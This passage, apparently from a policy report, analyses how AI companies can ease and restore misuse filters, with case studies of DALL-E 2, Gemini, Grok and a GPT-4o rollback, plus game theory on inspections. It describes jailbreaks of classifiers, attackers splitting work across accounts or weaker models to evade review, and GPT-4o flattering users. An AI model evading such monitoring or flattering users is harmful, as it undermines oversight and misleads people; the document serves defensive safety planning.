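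The 18 days between the suspension and the lifting of the controls show what can happen when nobody has agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal. They included negotiations as well as technical work, so they don't show how long a classifier takes to train. Anthropic pointed to the lack of an agreed standard when it proposed its severity scale. It also promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

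### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI published an unusually clear timeline of its April 2025 rollback, although the rollback had nothing to do with misuse. An update had made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which they did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

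The full correction therefore came about four days after the release was complete, and recognising the problem took roughly half of that time. The prompt change partly fixed the problem within hours. A company that needs a day to restore its old filter could likewise start with a quicker measure, such as switching to a weaker model for the affected topic.

OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision. Each change in the update had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem.

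The same mistake is easy to make with an eased filter. Users in the canary, including any attackers, will probably like it because it blocks them less. A reviewer may also notice something strange that no tripwire measures. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend manual triggers alongside automatic ones. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

### Users who don't want to lose access

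Restoring a filter takes away uses of the model that people have come to depend on. O'Brien and colleagues warn that restrictions can break customers' products and drive customers to less cautious competitors. They note that Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either model. They fear that companies will hesitate more once a model is part of many products. Delay also makes it harder to restore an eased filter, since a rollback in the first week disrupts far less work than one after six months.

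Withdrawing access can be contentious even after only three days. Freifeld reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to US officials two days after Fable 5 went offline. The government received much of the criticism in that case, but a company that restores its own filter will have to answer complaints itself, often without being able to describe the attack that caused the rollback.

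The company can reduce the resistance by telling customers at the start that the looser filter is a trial and may end without notice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing such restrictions into contracts, with exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service, so that a company doesn't face pressure to restore a dangerous model. They also recommend refunds or credits, and backup systems for customers whose work affects safety. For example, a hospital might agree in advance to switch to an older model or to human staff.

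### What a rollback can't undo

A restored filter blocks new requests but can't retract answers already given. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who has obtained and circulated a design for a dangerous pathogen. That incident can no longer be contained, though new restrictions can still prevent similar ones.

If an attacker used the looser filter to find a software flaw, the flaw becomes much less useful to them once people install a patch. After a rollback, the company should therefore search its logs for flaws the model revealed to suspected attackers and warn the software's makers. It can't do this for ordinary conversations more than a month old under 30-day retention, or at all under zero retention.

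A rival that has copied hundreds of thousands of answers can also keep training its own model on them after the company bans every account involved.

Attackers also keep what they have learned about the filter. In the earlier example, practice on the looser filter cut the time paid testers needed to beat the strict one from 20 hours to 14. Abuse may therefore settle above its original level after a rollback, so the company should test the restored filter against methods that worked during the trial.

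The company can restore a filter only where it controls access to the model. If it publishes the weights or somebody steals them, other people can run the model without the filter. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework.

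## What happened when filters were eased in the past

AI companies have loosened, withdrawn and restored limits on image generators several times since 2022. OpenAI let DALL-E 2 users edit photos of faces again in 2022. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in 2024, then restored the feature in stages. Users of xAI's Grok made millions of sexualised images around the turn of 2026, according to a count by outsiders.

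OpenAI's decision and Google's staged return were deliberate relaxations, like the changes to Fable 5's filters. The Grok surge followed the launch of a feature with weak filters, so it is better evidence of how quickly people exploit an opportunity for abuse than of what happens when a company eases a working filter.

### Photos of faces in DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from a text description and can edit photos that users upload. Users could turn uploads into deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*, OpenAI allowed such edits in an early version and then removed them for security reasons. Meanwhile, it kept widening access to the rest of the product.

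| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rule on faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and trusted users | OpenAI asks users not to share realistic faces |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | The same |
| 21 June | The same | Users may share realistic faces that DALL-E has generated |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from the waiting list | The filter rejects uploads that contain realistic faces |
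| 19 September | Still by invitation | Users may upload and edit faces, with the person's consent |
| Later in September | Anybody | The same |

The source for the June change is a user's post in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022), and the source for the July rule is OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI's later timeline dates some of these steps about a month earlier than its announcements did.

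Four months before OpenAI eased the rule, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that the company had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations and deactivated the accounts. That is at most about 150 confirmed violations per million such images.

But the figure came from a small, carefully chosen group that was subject to a stricter rule, so it couldn't predict what a much larger group would do with photos of real people. It also counted only violations that OpenAI could recognise from the image, so it could miss a harmless-looking picture of somebody's former partner that was part of a harassment campaign.

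OpenAI explained the September change in a message to users, which Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces. Users had asked for the feature, and one of them was a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to help patients visualise results. OpenAI had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent images, and had built new ways to detect misuse. It was also trying to reduce mistaken flags.

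OpenAI replaced a broad rule against faces with a narrower one against harmful uses of them. The broad rule was easier to enforce, because a classifier can detect a face but can't determine whether the person shown agreed to the upload. OpenAI's message about the change included no misuse figures and no criteria for blocking faces again.

The day after the change, PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) noted that DALL-E was still invitation-only. The existing users were in effect the first stage, but this stage was very large and ended within 11 days, when OpenAI removed the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported over 1.5 million users creating more than 2 million images a day, but gave no violation rate. Comparing misuse in August with misuse in October would not have separated the effect of the new rule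 from that of the new users.

A canary could have measured the effect of the rule quite easily, because breaches of an image policy are common enough to count, unlike the rarer kinds of misuse in the earlier canary examples. If the rate was still about 150 violations per million, 1% of the traffic would have produced 21 violations a week. An alarm set at 30 would then have gone off by chance in about 4% of weeks, and in about 98% of weeks if violations had doubled.

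Even a good result might have had little to do with OpenAI's filters. PetaPixel pointed out that the rival Stable Diffusion had almost no safety filters, so anyone who wanted to make deepfakes had an easier option. Easing filters in the same way would be riskier for a company whose model can do something no freely available model can.

### Gemini's images of people

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing generated historical pictures with obvious errors, such as American Founding Fathers of several ethnicities. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024), Google apologised on 21 February and paused the generation of all images of people the next day.

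Google, not attackers, caused the fault. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. The tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

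A safeguard can therefore become stricter as well as laxer without its developers intending it. A company can catch the added strictness by including harmless requests in its regular tests.

Public complaints appear to have prompted the pause. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) lists Elon Musk among the critics. Raghavan mentioned users' feedback but no internal measurement. Once Google accepted that there was a problem, it was able to act quickly because it could switch off images of people without changing the rest of Gemini.

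Four days after Google paused a Gemini image feature, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected it to return within a few weeks (Reuters, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*, 2024). The first users got it back after six months.

| Date | Who could generate images of people |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | Nobody |
| From late August 2024 | Some paying individuals and businesses, in English, as "early access" |
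| 9 October 2024 | Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, in English |
| 21 October 2024 | Businesses that paid for the Gemini add-on, in English |
| About late February 2025 | Some free users |

The October dates come from Google's *Release updates* (2025). The last row comes from Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Li checked several free accounts and found that only some had the feature. Google may have been running a canary, though a gradual technical rollout would look the same from outside.

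This is the most carefully staged of the three cases. Paying customers are a sensible first group because opening hundreds of paid accounts is expensive and each account leaves a payment record. They are also the customers a company most wants to please, and Google didn't say which reason mattered more.

Google also kept some restrictions when the feature returned. According to its *New in Gemini*, the company ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively violent or sexual scenes. It had improved its test sets and carried out red-teaming, as promised in February, when Michigan Public (2024) reported its plans for better launch processes.

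Google did not publish the test results or the standard each group's experience had to meet before Google gave the next group access. It said it would listen to early users' feedback. Feedback helps catch errors such as wrong uniforms in historical pictures, but it is a poor way to find misuse because successful attackers have no reason to report what they did.

Staff will order a rollback more readily if they expect it to last a week than if they have seen a "few weeks" turn into half a year. A company that writes down beforehand what a repaired filter has to achieve can at least tell customers what must happen before the rollback ends.

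### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the Musk company that owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. xAI had already added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering real photos |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
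| 6 January 2026 | Governments in several countries have complained |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image creation on the network to paying users |
| 14 January | X stops all users from having Grok's account put real people in revealing clothing |
| By 14 October | The company blocks UK users from making pornographic content in the separate Grok app |

The Independent gives the dates of the launch and the January restrictions. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the first restriction on 8 January, a day earlier than The Independent does. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, described the governments' reaction before X had restricted anything.

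Conger and colleagues at the New York Times found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. Several groups estimated how many were sexualised.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million, in nine days |
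| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | 3 million of 4.6 million, in 11 days |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | Sexualised images | 85% | No total |

The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center, a nonprofit that studies online hate, used a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised. The Center counted anybody in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes pictures that people may have requested of themselves. The three shares differ mostly because the counts used different definitions and covered different days, but even the lowest share amounts to abuse on an enormous scale.

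The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents 230 images, so the Center's published estimate is about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The fourteenfold rise in images includes harmless ones, so it doesn't measure *k*, the factor by which attacks multiply after a filter is eased. The newspaper didn't report what share of images were sexualised in the earlier nine days. If it was only 10%, the number of sexualised images of women rose almost sixtyfold. Several other things also changed within days: there was a new feature, it was free to use, and one of the best-known people in the world had just advertised it.

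The surge shows that earlier demand can be a poor predictor of later demand. Conger and colleagues compared it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A company that estimated demand from that forum would have expected a small group of dedicated users. Most people who might make such an image if it were free and took a one-sentence request had apparently never looked for a specialist site.

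### Why the response to Grok took so long

X first restricted the feature eight or nine days after Musk's post, and only after two weeks did it stop its account from undressing people in images for paying users. By the newspaper's lower estimate, the surge added about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

Difficulty measuring the abuse can't explain that delay. If 41% of images were sexualised images of women, a reviewer who looked at 20 random images would expect to find about eight of them, and would find none only about once in 38,000 tries. Outsiders noticed immediately. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, had identified about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the stream it observed.

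Neither company answered the newspaper's questions, so it is unknown whether X had an internal alarm. An alarm on volume would have gone off, but staff could have mistaken it for good news. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the network's history, but didn't mention the images. This is a good reason to put someone who isn't responsible for growth in charge of responding to alarms.

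X had relied mainly on punishing users after they misused Grok. A spokesperson told reporters that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Bans may deter someone who needs an account for weeks, but not thousands of users who each want one picture. Deleting a post also doesn't remove the copies people have already saved.

The restrictions were narrow. Charging for the feature sharply reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, but Futurism (2026) objected that anyone willing to pay could continue as before. The web version still produced explicit images for free. After the 14 January change, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could make sexual images in private.

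The fall in public images after January is weak evidence that total abuse fell, because outsiders could count what Grok posted on X but not the abuse that moved to the app. A company can see all its own products, but it can avoid this mistake only if its alarms cover every one of them.

Regulators have been much slower than the researchers who counted Grok's sexualized images. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported on 22 January that several countries had banned Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X that month. It examined how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content and how X had handled their reports. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law.

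The investigation separately found that accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X in some circumstances, and X then changed this. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

The European Commission is investigating too. In December, as an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the case raises the question of whether Europe needs more rules or has to enforce the ones it has. A regulator's finding comes far too late to serve as an alarm.

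### The cases that nobody hears about

These three cases are a biased sample because of how they became known. Suppose companies ease 100 filters, five of the changes go badly, and journalists cover four of the failures and two of the 95 successes. Someone following the news would see four failures in six cases and conclude that easing a filter usually goes badly, when the true failure rate is 5%.

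Other failures never become public. Everybody could see Grok's images, but somebody who gets help with a cyberattack keeps the conversation private. News coverage could therefore make easing look safer than it is for that kind of misuse. The two distortions work in opposite directions and nobody knows how large either one is, so it isn't possible to calculate a failure rate from these cases.

Selection can also make internal alarms look less effective than they are. Public complaints came before both the Gemini pause and the Grok restrictions, but a company whose own alarm went off on the first day could restore its filter before anybody outside noticed, and that case would be missing from the list. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback is a partial exception, and outsiders know the details mainly because the company chose to publish them.

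The cases mainly show what can happen. Grok's users were abusing a new feature on a large scale within about a day, so a weekly count can be too slow when a one-sentence prompt is enough for an attack. But these users were mostly opportunists copying a public example, and a group planning an attack on a power grid would probably behave differently.

| | DALL-E 2, 2022 | Gemini, 2024–25 | Grok, 2025–26 |
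|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Deliberate relaxation | Faulty launch, then a deliberate and staged return | Launch with weak filters |
| Who got it first | Existing users, then everybody within 11 days | Paying users in English, then some free users | X users, including free ones |
| Alarms set in advance | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Reversal | None announced that month | All images of people, about three weeks after launch | Partial, after 8 or 9 days and again after 14; app restricted in the UK by October |
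| What prompted it | – | Public complaints | Pressure from governments and the public |
| Outcome data | A violation rate from before the change only | None published | Independent counts of public images; UK and EU investigations |

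## Whether a change in attackers' incentives can be detected in time

The staged design protects people only if the company notices new abuse and restores the old filter before the abuse does serious harm:

detection delay + decision time + rollback time < time from the first new attempts to serious harm

Canaries, tripwires and drills shorten the time defenders need to detect renewed abuse and respond to it. The time attackers need to cause harm depends on what they are trying to do, and can range from minutes to months.

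### One design, two kinds of abuse

The hypothetical weapons project in the bounty example took 60 requests over 90 days with the looser filter. Suppose each request has a 5% chance of being flagged by the old classifier and recognised by a reviewer, and that reviews take three days. Another attacker uses the same model to break into a business's network, making five requests in three hours. Both attackers face the prepared company from the rollback example, which needs about 3.5 hours to confirm an alarm and restore the old filter everywhere.

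| | Weapons project | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 in 90 days | 5 in 3 hours |
| Chance that reviewers ever recognise one | 95% | 23% |
| Detection delay, including review | About a month on average | At least 3 days |
| Decision and rollback | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Time to serious harm | 90 days | 3 hours |
| Chance of a response in time | About 95% | None |

Reviewers have 60 chances to notice the weapons project, so they can miss most of them and still catch it. The break-in would succeed even if the alarm went off at the first request, because the rollback alone takes longer than the attack. Suspending accounts automatically would be faster, but in the earlier example the classifier raised 10,000 false flags for nine true ones, so nearly all the suspended users would be innocent. When one session is enough to do the harm, the company needs the safeguard it wants to ease,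 because that safeguard blocks the answer.

Even a timely response may not stop the weapons project. If the company restores the strict filter after 20 requests, the remaining 40 take 100 days instead of 60, and the attacker keeps the first 20 answers. Identifying the attacker matters more here than restoring the filter.

The International Atomic Energy Agency sets a similar condition for nuclear inspectors. According to its glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Conversion time excludes transport and assembly, so the standard allows some extra time. An AI company could do the same by timing the fastest credible misuse project and leaving out the steps that don't need the model.

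Mathematicians have modelled late detection in two ways. *Timely inspection and deterrence* sets a critical time, after which detecting a violation counts as a failure. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) has the inspector's loss grow in proportion to the delay. A biological weapon fits the first model, and repeated break-ins fit the second. For example, if easing the filter leads to break-ins at 10 more organisations a week and the company takes two weeks to respond, 20 organisations are harmed. The company can't prevent the first break-in, but each day it cuts from the delay prevents some of the later ones. Before the trial, it should decide whether it could accept 20 break-ins.

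### A simulation of sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of safeguards. In their model, novices start weapons projects at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the AI assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Anyone partway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the faster speed that the unprotected assistant allows. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk climbs quickly and then levels off at a higher value.

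With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit. The paper assumes that the developer needs a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it concludes that the developer could respond in time. It calls the month an arbitrary stand-in and says that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, which it leaves as an open problem.

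The month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the simulation allows about two months to notice it. That may be more than enough time to notice a universal jailbreak, which paid testers can find and outsiders may publish. But if more people start attacking unchanged safeguards, testers have no new flaw to find.

Like the uplift model, the simulation assumes a fixed rate of attempts, but that rate changes when attackers' incentives shift. Risk in the model is proportional to attempts, so if a company's estimated risk is a third of its limit, a fourfold rise in attempts puts it a third over the limit.

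The same thing happens to the time available. Suppose for simplicity that risk rises in a straight line from near zero and reaches the limit after three months.

| Attempts after the failure | Risk after one month, as a share of the limit | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 3 months |
| Doubled | 67% | 6 weeks |
| Tripled | 100% | 1 month |
| Quadrupled | 133% | 23 days |

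If attackers make four times as many attempts, a company that takes a month to respond is about a week late, even if it notices the failure on the first day.

The table is too pessimistic if the new attackers start from scratch. In the earlier example, the project takes 30 days without any safeguards, so nobody who begins on the day of the failure can finish within the first month, and a one-month response would still be just in time. The table is about right if the new attackers are already well prepared, because somebody who has worked through 50 of the 60 steps without the model needs only 10 more answers. The company therefore needs to know how many people are waiting and how far they have got, and it can't learn either from the simulation.

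### How long real abuse has lasted

The September threat report mentioned earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives durations for several operations that used Claude.

| Operation | Duration |
|---|---|
| Members of an extortion group attack other organisations with one victim's stolen API key (a code that gives software access to the model) | About three weeks |
| A lone activist attacks European parties and media, using only stolen keys | A month |
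| A criminal attacks about 30 AI companies with similar techniques | About four days |
| An extortionist copies over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| An extortionist breaks into a software company and takes its data in bulk | Hours |

These durations give a sense of scale, but they aren't detection delays, because Anthropic doesn't say when its first alarm went off in these cases. The three weeks might have ended with an alarm, or with the key's owner noticing the bill. A delay of three or four weeks would be acceptable in detecting a weapons project that takes three months, but the activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of his 42 targets during his month.

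The sample also leaves out operations that Anthropic never noticed, which may have lasted longest. Anthropic found at least one operation, a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, after an outside tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence.

The delay between the start of misuse and visible signs of it can be roughly estimated for one influence operation. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, and most of the accounts promoting them on X were created in June and July 2025. Anthropic dates the signs of coordination to 11 September, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. That is between six weeks and three and a half months after the accounts were created, but the delay may have been shorter if the agency started using Claude after opening them.

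Timing also depends on when in an operation attackers start using the model. People running influence campaigns often use Claude for planning, so Anthropic can sometimes stop a campaign before it has an audience. The trend is less favourable in cyberattacks, where Anthropic found, in its analysis of 832 banned accounts, that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. If an attacker's first request comes late, the company has less time to act on it before the harm occurs.

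### What brings attackers back

Other things besides easing a filter can also change attackers' incentives. The table shows where each kind of change would become visible.

| Cause | Canary compared with control | Shadow scoring | Bounty | Outside intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News that the filter is looser | Yes, if attackers can get into the canary | Yes, for requests the company now allows | No | Forum posts, demand for accounts |
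| A more capable model | No, both groups rise | Yes | Partly, if successful jailbreaks yield more | Attempts to steal access |
| A rival's tighter filter | No, both groups rise | Yes | No | The rival's announcement |
| A cheaper bypass | Only if it fails on the old filter | Only if the old classifier recognises it | Yes, if testers find it | Public posts, criminal markets |
| A political event | No, both groups rise | Yes | No | The news |

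Comparing the canary with the control group works well for the first cause but can hide the others. If an election doubles the attempts in both groups, the ratio between them stays the same while twice as many attacks get past the looser filter. So the company also needs the absolute limits that Google recommends for canaries.

A company that announces an easing knows which date to look at. Anthropic announced its looser biology filter on 7 August 2026 and named topics it would still block, so analysts could compare the weeks before and after. But Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. These are the attackers that the old classifier, and a reviewer reading its flags, are most likely to miss.

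A more capable model makes getting past its filters more valuable to attackers. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. Anthropic learned of this demand before the model went on sale.

A rival's decision can also change attackers' incentives. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June 2026, some attackers may have moved to other companies' models. Those companies would then see more attacks without having changed anything themselves. They could learn the cause from the rival's announcement, but they would learn how many attackers to expect only if the rival shared data about the accounts it had banned.

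An attacker's costs include access to the model. Stolen keys let attackers work at someone else's expense and under their name, so a large supply of cheap keys can increase attempts even if the filter is as hard to beat as before. Outside reports help reveal new bypasses, as when Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's filter. Anthropic has since invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

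Some political events are predictable. Anthropic's threat report describes false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election, and a Kenyan operator preparing posts for the 2027 election. A company can avoid widening a trial just before a major vote, or hire more reviewers for those weeks, but it can't plan this way for an unexpected war.

### Attackers who wait, stay rare or split their work

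An organised group has a good reason not to attack during a trial. The would-be attacker in the first example made $800 after costs from an attack under the looser filter. A group that could earn this in each of the ten weeks after full release would make $8,000. If attacking during the trial has a 20% chance of causing a rollback, the group would gain $800 but lose an expected $1,600 in later earnings, so it does better to wait for full release.

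Unconnected attackers have little reason to wait. If there are 1,000 of them and each adds only 0.1% to the chance of a rollback, attacking during the trial reduces an attacker's expected future profit by only $8. Each attacks as soon as he can get the looser filter, even though their combined attacks will probably cause a rollback. Trials are therefore better at detecting crowds of unconnected attackers, like the one that abused Grok, than disciplined groups. To catch a group that waited, the company has to treat the full release as another stage and keep the old classifier and the alarms running for at least as long as the slowest attack takes.

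Other attackers can make themselves harder to detect by using the strongest model only for the requests that need it. If an attack takes 60 requests and reviewers have a 5% chance of recognising each one, they would catch an attacker who sends all 60 to the strongest model 95% of the time. That falls to 40% if the attacker sends 50 of the easier requests to a weaker model with no filter. An alarm set at one credible case still works in principle, but only if someone recognises that case.

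Attackers can split their work over many accounts to get around the rule of reviewing only accounts with three flagged conversations. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. He gave himself away because his software requested the same batch every time: 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic has built detectors for such patterns.

Linking accounts by payment method works against people who open their own accounts, but not against those who steal them. The activist in the threat report switched between stolen keys, each belonging to a different real customer, so his requests were mixed with the customers' own. To find him, an analyst would have to notice that several unrelated customers had suddenly started doing the same unusual work.

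### What inspections can force attackers to do

Game theorists have studied a closely related problem, the inspection game, since the arms-control talks of the 1960s. In this game, an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses of these games in disarmament, auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

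In the simplest version, the inspector would rather not inspect if the other side obeys, and the other side would rather break the rule if nobody inspects. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the result: both sides have to act at random, and some violations always remain. If an inspection costs *c* and catches a violation with probability λ, and preventing a violation saves *l*, inspecting pays for itself only when the violation rate is above

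*q* = *c* / (λ*l*)

If a review costs $5 and catches half of all violations, and each missed violation costs the company $10,000, then *q* is one in 1,000, ignoring any fine that the inspector collects. A company that considers only its costs would stop reviewing conversations at random once abuse fell below that rate, which would give attackers a reason to return.

The attackers' gain doesn't appear in the formula, but when attacks become more profitable, the inspector has to inspect more often to bring violations back to the same rate. A company with a fixed review budget can't do this, so it should expect abuse to rise even if its classifier works as well as before. To be able to increase inspections, it needs a reserve of reviewers as well as an alarm.

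von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections for a longer series of periods. The other side can see when an inspection happens. Suppose there are four weeks and one inspection, each violation gains the attacker one unit, and getting caught costs one unit and ends the game. If the inspector always inspects in the first week, the attacker breaks the rule in the other three. If she always inspects in the last week, he breaks it in the first three.

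The inspector does better by committing to a random schedule. She has a 1 in 5 chance of inspecting in the first week. If she hasn't inspected yet, the chance rises to 1 in 4 in the second week and 1 in 3 in the third, and she is certain to inspect in the fourth. The attacker then gains nothing by breaking the rule before the inspection, so he obeys until it happens and breaks the rule in every remaining week, an average of 1.2 times instead of three.

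A company that monitors closely during the trial and relaxes afterwards is like the inspector in von Stengel's game who has used up her inspections. It can avoid this by never announcing the end of close monitoring and by choosing the weeks for extra reviews at random. The company is also worse off than the inspector because its reviewers miss some attacks and a banned attacker can open another account, whereas in the game an inspection always catches a violation and the attacker can't come back.

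Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who has to tell attackers from normal users. The attacker chooses his behaviour *v* and receives

*R*(*v*) − *c*_d if the classifier catches him, and *R*(*v*) if it doesn't.

The attacker keeps the reward *R*(*v*) even when caught, like the maker of a malicious app who earns money until the app store removes it. He also keeps it under shadow scoring, because he has his answer before anyone reads the flag.

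Detection therefore deters him only if *c*_d, the cost of getting caught, is high enough. If losing an account costs $1,000, a 10% chance of detection removes the profit from an abuse worth $100, and a 60% chance removes it from one worth $600. If he can replace the account for $200, the $600 abuse is still profitable even when detection is certain. Identity checks make lost accounts expensive to replace, so they can deter abuse more than a better classifier can.

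According to Dritsoula and colleagues, a clever attacker copies only the kinds of normal traffic that bring the highest reward. The defender's best response is to rank behaviour by its value to an attacker and vary the cut-off at random. For an AI company, this means choosing conversations for review by how valuable the answer would be to an attacker, even if the conversation looks ordinary. The company can vary the selection from week to week and still keep its tripwires fixed, as long as it records each conversation's chance of review and uses that to weight the counts. It should not vary the blocking threshold between requests, because an attacker could resend a request until it got through.

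These results assume that both sides know what each stands to gain and lose, and calculate correctly. Many real attackers are careless, so inspections will catch more of them than the theory predicts. The theory better describes organised groups and states, which do the most damage.

### The case for the design and the case against it

Even if every dangerous attacker waits until the trial ends, the design can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose that after full release there are 100 successful attacks a week that the old filter would have stopped. A company without the design learns of them from victims after eight weeks and needs two more to train a stricter classifier, by which time there have been 1,000 attacks. A company with the design still has its old classifier scoring traffic, so it might get an alarm after a week and a half and restore the filter the same day, after about 150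 attacks. It learned nothing about these attackers from the trial, but it can respond quickly because it has already built the alarm and practised the rollback.

The argument against the design is that it counts only people who have already attacked, but the decision to widen access depends on how many others would start. In the first example, an attack under the strict filter costs $500 and has a 1% chance of success, so it is worth trying only for someone who values success at more than $50,000. Under the looser filter, an attack costs $200 and has a 10% chance of success, which lowers that threshold to $2,000. The increase in attempts depends on how many people value success between the two thresholds. If nobody does, *k* is 1. If halving the value always doubles the number of people who value success at least that much, *k* is 25. A small canary whose members don't know they are in it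 would produce the same results in both cases.

Repeated bounties answer part of this objection. They give the company up-to-date estimates of the chance and cost of success, and so of the $2,000 threshold, and they can show when a new technique lowers it to $500. The company still needs evidence about demand to estimate how many people value success above the threshold.

Prices on criminal markets are one source of evidence. Anthropic says that stolen keys and accounts have resale value in established markets. If sellers can show that an account has the looser filter, the premium buyers pay for it indicates how much they value the easing, possibly before anyone attacks. Fraud makes these prices unreliable. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model, and it stole its customers' logins. A company can record advertised prices without buying anything, but it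 may have to pay criminals to check that an offer is genuine.

Decoy accounts avoid false flags. Thieves constantly search public code, mobile apps and websites for exposed keys, so a company can plant decoy keys where only a thief would look. Any use of such a key is suspicious, and the company can send the requests to a weak model so that the thief gets nothing dangerous. If thieves use 5 decoys a week before an easing and 20 afterwards, demand has probably risen. The company could also make some decoys look as if they belonged to users with looser filters and see whether thieves prefer them. Decoys measure interest among people who steal keys, but they don't detect a trained biologist who opens an account in his own name.

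The company could also restore the strict filter at random times, for example for one week in ten. In the weapons example, this would lengthen the project from 90 days to about 94 and reduce the number of people who persist long enough to finish by about 6%, which is a small gain for the inconvenience to honest users. The strict weeks are more useful for measurement. If the company restores the strict filter for randomly chosen accounts, it has a control group again, even a year after everyone else got the looser one. It could then tell whether the looser filter caused a new wave of attacks or whether they would have happened anyway.
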